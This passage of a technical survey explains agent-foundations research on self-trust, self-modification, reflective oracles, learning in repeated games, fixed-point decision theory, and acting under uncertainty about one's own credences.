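A third option is to trust successors only about certain kinds of claim. Fallenstein and Soares cite a construction by Fallenstein of an infinite sequence of sound theories. It covers claims that something holds up to time t, for every t, where a computation can check each case. One such claim is that for every t, the agent causes no disaster up to time t. Each theory proves that any claim of this form provable in the next theory is true, so an agent that uses these theories can approve successors indefinitely. The theories still get weaker in one respect, since each proves that the next is consistent, which the next can't prove about itself.

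A false claim about every time fails at some ordinary time, and a computation will find the failure. "The button gets pressed eventually" is a different kind of claim. If it is false, no amount of waiting will refute it, so pressing the button can be deferred from each theory to the next.

Discounting, which gives later events less and less weight, makes this restricted trust more useful. It turns the claim that one plan is at least as good as another into a claim about every pair of cut-off times, one for each plan. For each pair, the first plan's utility up to its cut-off, plus the most it could gain afterwards, must be at least the second plan's utility up to its own cut-off. A computation can check each pair if the utilities and discounts are computable. *Vingean Reflection* mentions other attempts to avoid the obstacle, including Marcello's Waterfall, under which an agent procrastinates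 because it trusts itself, and a modified version that prevents this procrastination.

### When an agent has no reason to change itself

Demski and colleagues approach trust through decisions instead of proofs. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self's actions, given the opportunity. They sketch three theorems about agents that maximise expected utility using updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation.

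In their model, a policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. A self-modifying action changes some of these assignments. For every such action, the agent has another that looks the same from outside without changing the policy. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to rewire itself.

The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes a fair environment, where the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. Any policy with self-modification then has the same expected utility as some policy without it that produces the same behaviour, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and never has to trust a later one. They want results for an agent that can't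 predict exactly what its later self will do.

An agent that chooses each action separately is closer to this, but it can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must choose twice between pressing a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does best to press red too, and gets $5. It would do better to force itself to press green both times. A second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent as the action it would actually take. The agent then has no reason to modify itself, but the assumption is almost the same as this conclusion.

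The main theorem gives the agent a reason to trust itself. Suppose the agent is considering a modification that would force it to take some action later. Each modification may change only one later choice, and it may not force a further modification. The proof then compares the modification with the alternatives:

1. By a finer fairness assumption, the modification is worth exactly as much as its harmless twin would be if the agent took the forced action later anyway.
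2. This is at most the value of the best possible pair of actions, consisting of a harmless action now and any action later.
3. The agent expects to do at least that well if its later action is whichever one belongs to the best pair, even if it doesn't know which action that is.
4. The agent is certain that this is also the action its decision rule will recommend later.
5. The agent is certain that it will follow the rule. The best harmless action now is therefore worth at least as much as the modification.

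Lines 3, 4 and 5 rest on separate assumptions about what the agent believes. The agent needs to know only that it will follow its rule and that the rule is good, not what it will do later. It therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, but it may be indifferent. An indifferent agent could give up a desirable property without counting it as a loss.

Line 5 requires the agent to have beliefs about its own expected utilities, which are averages weighted by its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest that a better version of the theorem could use the framework of the 2013 draft to handle this self-reference, though no computer could run the resulting agent. But if two actions have exactly the same expected utility, an agent with approximate introspection can be unsure which of them its rule will pick, because it may believe that one is better by an infinitesimal amount. Line 4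 requires certainty that two maximisations pick the same action, so it might have to allow for ties.

Demski and colleagues also suggest building a more realistic version with logical inductors, which a computer can run in principle. But an updateless agent relies on its initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't yet had time to compute much.

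Line 3 contains the most demanding assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. An agent that underestimates its later self may have a reason to force a choice now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by letting the agent's estimate fall short by up to ε. This error doesn't grow in the remaining steps, so the agent never prefers a modification by more than ε. If ε is 0.02, for example, it might still modify itself for an expected gain of 0.01. To rule out such modifications in the long run, the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, across all the later choices that a modification could affect.

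## How does approximate self-knowledge affect decisions and games?

Decisions rarely depend on tiny differences in probability, but an infinitesimal error in an agent's knowledge of its own probabilities can matter when the agent has to evaluate an action it is certain it won't take. The probability of that action is itself at most infinitesimal, so an infinitesimal error about it can change the decision.

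### The action the agent never takes

A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrated the problem with a choice between two actions. The sentence G is equivalent to P('G') < 0.1, so an agent with approximate introspection gives G a probability of 0.1. Action A pays $10 if G is false and nothing otherwise, while action B always pays $5. A is worth $9 on average, so the agent should choose it.

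Suppose the agent estimates what each action would pay on the assumption that it takes that action, and then takes the action with the higher estimate. It makes these estimates with inner P, because its decision rule is a formula in its own language. The reader described an agent with the following beliefs:

- It gives A probability 0 and B probability 1.
- It gives G probability 0.1.
- It is certain that its probability for A is below 1/n, for every n we could write down.
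- It is certain that its probability for G, given that it takes A, is above 0.5.

Because of the last belief, the agent thinks A is worth less than $5, so it takes B, just as it expected.

The agent's probability for G given A is its probability for "G and A" divided by its probability for A. Outer P gives both claims probability 0, so this ratio is undefined. Approximate introspection makes the agent certain that the inner probabilities are smaller than every 1/n, but they can still be positive infinitesimals, and the principle doesn't restrict their ratio. If P('A') is an infinitesimal δ and P('G and A') is 0.6δ, the ratio is 0.6, and A looks worth only $4.

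We can adapt the existence proof to show that these beliefs are consistent. We use only assignments that give A probability 0, and we require the agent to be certain that the ratio is 0.6. Any finite number of true interval claims is consistent with P('A') being a small positive number and P('G and A') being 0.6 times as large. The decision rule picks B in all such models, so A still has probability 0.

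The same method produces an agent that takes A. If A has probability 1, the agent knows the ratio is close to 0.1, so A looks worth about $9. Approximate introspection is therefore compatible with either choice, and the agent's expectation is self-fulfilling, as with a truth-teller. The agent can make the same mistake without the self-reference in G, for example if A pays $10 unless it rains and the agent thinks rain is 10% likely.

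Requiring the agent to have accurate self-knowledge even on the assumption that it takes A is too strong, as a reply to the reader explains. If the agent knew, on that assumption, that it rates B above A, it would conclude that it takes B, which contradicts the assumption. We could instead make the agent take any action to which it gives probability exactly 0. The agent is then certain that P('A') is positive, so the ratio always has a value, but that value can still be 0.6.

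The reply suggests a different decision rule that doesn't assume the agent takes the action. A's payoff depends only on G, so the agent can multiply $10 by its probability that G is false. The result is about $9, whatever the agent expects to do. According to the reply, if several agents choose this way and each one's payoff depends on what the others do, they will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

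### Programs that ask about each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proves a result of this kind about programs. Two programs can't always predict each other by running each other's code, because the first would have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on forever. The paper instead lets programs consult a reflective oracle. For any rational number p and any program M that always outputs 0 or 1, a program can ask the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above p.

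- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, independently each time.

M can consult the same oracle, even about itself. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that it outputs 1. If q were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes, the program would always output 0, and q would be 0. If q were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer no, and q would be 1. So q must be exactly 0.5. Since the program outputs 1 only after a no, the oracle must answer at random, with equal probability of yes and no.

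With a threshold of 0.3, the same argument shows that the oracle must answer no 30% of the time and yes 70%. An agent with approximate introspection divides its confidence about the 30% liar in the same proportions. The existence proofs are also similar, and both use Kakutani's theorem.

But the oracle's answers are random, while the agent is only uncertain. If we run the program a thousand times, it will output 1 about 300 times, and none of the oracle's answers will be wrong, because either answer is allowed at exactly 0.3. The agent assigns the liar a probability of 0.3, and this makes the liar a false claim about the agent.

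Still, a program with an oracle has much the same kind of self-knowledge as the agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows how a program can estimate any program's output probability by using the oracle to check whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries locate the probability to within 0.001. No number of queries can establish the exact value this way, because the oracle may answer at random when the threshold equals the probability.

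### Matching pennies

An agent with a reflective oracle can find the better of two actions, 0 and 1, by asking a single question. We scale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and let E be a program that simulates the consequences of both actions and outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities of the two outcomes. Overall, E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. In a tie the answer may be random, but then both actions are equally good.

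We can apply this to the choice between A and B by replacing G with a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.1. If $10 has utility 1 and A is action 1, then A has expected utility 0.9 and B has 0.5. E therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.7, so the agent takes A. This is a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause. The agent never has to condition on taking an action that has probability 0.

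In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if their choices match, and otherwise the second wins. If both players were deterministic and could predict each other, no outcome would be consistent, because whoever was about to lose would switch.

Now suppose both players use the oracle, with heads as action 1 and a win as utility 1. Let s be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and t the probability that the second does. By the formula above, the first player's version of E outputs 1 with probability t, and the second player's with probability 1 − s. So the first player always chooses heads if t is above 1/2 and always chooses tails if t is below 1/2. The second player always chooses tails if s is above 1/2 and always chooses heads if s is below 1/2.

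If t were above 1/2, then s would be 1, so t would be 0. If t were below 1/2, then s would be 0, so t would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so t is 1/2. The second player randomises only if s is also 1/2, so each player chooses heads half the time, which is the only Nash equilibrium of the game.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. Every equilibrium of a game with rational-valued payoffs also corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, if both players win when the pennies match, one oracle leads them both to choose heads, another leads them both to choose tails, and a third leads them both to choose at random. The players don't choose the oracle, so the theorem doesn't explain how they would coordinate on the better equilibria.

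The construction also works in reverse for some finite sets of questions, where an equilibrium of a suitable game gives the oracle's answers. A three-player game is enough for the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The first player chooses the oracle's answer, the second has to match the first player's probabilities, and the third enforces this by playing a variant of matching pennies against the second.

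These agents consider only what their own action causes, so they defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, even against exact copies of themselves. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. This drawback was already mentioned in the reply on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

### Agents that learn about each other

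Players who don't know each other's programs have to learn by watching each other play. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that in an infinitely repeated game, players who update by Bayes' rule and respond optimally to their beliefs will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. The main condition is that their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning roughly that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

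This condition is hard to meet because the other players are also responding to their beliefs about everyone else. It requires a class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Wyeth and colleagues describe a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until a fixed step or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. If you believe your opponent uses one of these strategies, your best response is also one of them.

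The class of all computable strategies doesn't work. An opponent could run any computable prediction method and choose the action the method gives a lower probability, so a player who can learn to predict every computable opponent must use an uncomputable method. That player's own strategy may then be outside the class, and the other players may assign it zero probability.

Wyeth and colleagues instead use the class of strategies that programs with a reflective oracle can follow. It includes every computable strategy and a mixture that gives positive weight to every strategy in the class. A player can use this mixture to represent its beliefs about an opponent. A program with the oracle can also compute a best response to the mixture, so the class contains that response too. Bayesian players with these beliefs eventually play close to an equilibrium in which nobody could gain more than a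 small amount ε by changing strategy. In repeated matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time, although a player who maximises expected utility never needs to randomise.

Players may not know the rules of the game either, or even that there are other players. Bayesian players can then go wrong because they think experimenting is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling to encourage exploration. Each player picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player is within ε of a best response then tends to 1. A 2016 conference version included this result, and the 2025 version also solves Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

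An earlier result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule this out. If we add a small random real number to each payoff in matching pennies, heads and tails will almost certainly never have exactly the same value for a player. The players therefore won't randomise, so they must either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their own theorem doesn't cover payoffs with arbitrary real numbers added. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. So the players' random behaviour depends on exact ties, just as the self-referential program's did.

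The theorems also require all players to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues consider this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They show that a program can approach the answers of some reflective oracles by revising its guesses forever, but separate players who do this might not approach the same oracle.

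A single agent that predicts itself avoids this difficulty. Wyeth and colleagues apply their results to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. It chooses the action that looks best now, given how it expects to behave later. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the strategies it considers possible for itself include the one it follows, but didn't construct a class of strategies with this property. The strategies that use a reflective oracle form such a class. Gaps remain in the argument that Self-AIXI will eventually act as well as an agent that plans.

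*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers agents that are part of the world they predict. Their beliefs are a mixture over possible universes, each described by a program that can consult an oracle about the mixture. A universe can therefore contain agents that predict with this same mixture, as the grain-of-truth condition requires. The paper proves that suitable oracles exist.

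### Choosing among self-consistent beliefs

The truth-teller, the game in which both players want to match, and the choice between A and B all have more than one self-consistent solution. *FixDT* (Demski, 2023) proposes that an agent in these cases should choose the solution it prefers.

In fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), the agent starts with a function b from probability distributions to probability distributions, rather than with a single distribution. b(p) is what the agent thinks would happen if it believed p. The agent must choose a p for which b(p) = p, so that holding those beliefs doesn't make them wrong. If there are several, it chooses the one with the highest expected utility. At least one such p exists if b is continuous, or if b satisfies the weaker conditions of Kakutani's theorem, as in the 2013 draft.

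Demski gives the example of a news network whose reports can cause or prevent bank runs. To put numbers on this, suppose that if the network reports a probability x that a bank will survive the week, the bank's actual chance is x². A forecast of 0.9 is then inaccurate, because the bank survives only 81% of the time. The only accurate forecasts are 0, which makes depositors panic, and 1, which keeps them calm. Since both are honest, the network should choose 1 and save the bank.

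The same idea can cover ordinary actions. A robot's motor could be wired to turn on whenever the robot believes it probably will, so the robot would turn on the motor by believing this. Suppose the agent in the first example takes A if it gives A a probability above 1/2. Being certain of taking A is a fixed point worth $9, and being certain of taking B is a fixed point worth $5. There may also be a fixed point at exactly 1/2, but it is worth at most $7.50. An agent that follows FixDT chooses A, and it evaluates A using beliefs in which A has probability 1, so the problem of dividing by 0 doesn't arise.

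However, the agent has to know how the world responds to its beliefs, and Demski doubts that it can learn this. Suppose the network gives equal weight to the true hypothesis, that the chance of survival is x², and a false one, that it is x/2. It then expects the chance of survival to be

x²/2 + x/4

and the only forecast between 0 and 1 that equals this is 0. The network forecasts that the bank will fail, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the network has no reason to give the false one less weight, and it never tries the forecast that would have saved the bank. The agent that takes B is in a similar position, because it never finds out what A would have paid.

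Even without a false hypothesis, the network may be unable to keep its forecasts close to 1. If it forecasts 0.9 and observes that 81% of similar banks survive, it will lower its forecast to 0.81. It will then see about 66% survive, then 43%, and so on towards 0. Demski calls 0 an attractive fixed point and 1 a repulsive one, and argues that agents can learn only the attractive ones, which may be much worse than the repulsive ones. The network could deliberately inflate its forecasts, but then they would be inaccurate, and viewers could correct for the bias.

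In a comment on *FixDT*, a reviewer asks what is so bad about choosing only among attractive fixed points, and sketches how an agent could then learn what it controls. Suppose the agent observes two switches. It controls one of them and the other is a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. If it believes with probability x that the switch it controls will be up, the switch is up with probability

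f(x) = 1/2 + ∛(2x − 1)/2

so a belief of 0.6 gives the switch about a 79% chance of being up. At first, the agent thinks it is equally likely to control either switch. For the first switch, its self-consistent beliefs are then about 0.32, 0.5 and 0.68. If it wants this switch up, it chooses 0.68. If it does control the switch, the switch will be up about 85% of the time, which is evidence of control. As the agent becomes more confident that it controls the switch, the highest self-consistent belief moves towards 1. With a cube in place of the cube root, 0.5 is the only self-consistent belief at the start, and the agent has nothing to choose between.

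This sketch works because the outcome the agent wants is attractive, which isn't true of the bank's survival. Another reader thought all learners have this limitation, since nobody would discover that some absurd ritual would bring about utopia. Demski accepted the comparison, but pointed out that an agent that must always hold self-consistent beliefs can't test a fixed point it doesn't already believe in.

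### Acting without knowing one's credences

People can be wrong about their own credences by far more than an infinitesimal, and they may also be unsure what they want or what they can do. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein ask how such an agent should act. Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, the agent can know that it does.

They begin with a principle called Anti-Futility, under which a rational agent won't choose an option that must turn out worse than the alternative, given the agent's actual credences, utilities and available acts. An agent that maximises expected utility can violate this principle if it is unsure of its own credences, because it will accept losing bets about them, like those in Uchii's argument.

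Isaacs and Levinstein let the agent stay uncertain, but change how it acts. They propose a "self-confident" decision theory, in which an agent should maximise expected utility using its credences conditional on its actual decision situation (its credences, utilities and available acts). The agent can follow this theory without knowing what its credences are, just as ordinary decision theory bases an agent's actions on the credences it has, whatever it believes them to be.

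In their main example, an agent called Jane has a credence in rain that is either high, at 0.6, or low, at 0.4, and she thinks each is equally likely. In either case she treats the weather as independent of which credence she has. She can buy two tickets for 25 cents each:

- Ticket 1 pays a dollar if it rains and her credence is low.
- Ticket 2 pays a dollar if it doesn't rain and her credence is high.

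If her credence is high, she gives ticket 1 a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 chance of paying and ticket 2 a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance. She maximizes ordinary expected utility, so she buys only ticket 1, which can't pay when her credence is high. If her credence is low, she buys only ticket 2, which can't pay when her credence is low.

If a self-confident Jane has a high credence, she conditions on that fact. Ticket 1 then has no chance of paying and ticket 2 has a 0.4 chance, so she buys ticket 2. If her credence is low, she buys ticket 1.

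| Jane's gain in cents | Rain, high credence | Rain, low credence | No rain, high credence | No rain, low credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Self-confident | −25 | +75 | +75 | −25 |

Isaacs and Levinstein also appeal to a theorem by I. J. Good. When an agent's acts neither affect the state of the world nor provide evidence about it, the agent expects to choose at least as well if it first conditions its present credences on the true answer to some question. But they note that this result applies only to a particular credence function, so it doesn't follow that an agent unsure of its credences will expect to do better by conditioning them, whatever they are. The theorem can also fail when acts and states aren't independent. Isaacs and Levinstein still recommend the conditional credences then, since these are more accurate in expectation.

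An obvious objection is that this theory can't guide anyone. A self-confident agent would bet her life for a nickel that she is in exactly the decision situation she is in. She would win, but she might expect to die and not know why she had accepted the bet. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that ordinary decision theory has the same defect. Someone who doesn't know her credence in rain can't work out whether to bet on rain, even though the theory gives an answer. That is a fair reply about people who can't tell what the theory recommends, but accepting a bet that one expects to be fatal is still just as strange.

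The proposal also has trouble with agents that have approximate introspection, because it assumes that an agent gives its actual decision situation positive probability. Such an agent is always wrong about its credence in the liar with a threshold of 1, so it assigns probability 0 to having exactly the credences it has. Conditioning on its decision situation therefore requires dividing by 0 again.

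We could instead condition only on the credences that matter for the choice. Suppose the agent gives the 30% liar probability 0.3, and gives some positive probability to its credence being exactly 0.3. Conditional on that, the liar is false, so a self-confident agent will bet against it at any odds, and win. But if a degree of belief is a disposition to bet, as Ramsey held, this agent has credence 0 in the liar, which would make the liar true. Isaacs and Levinstein answer this objection by denying that we can read an agent's credences from its bets in the usual way.
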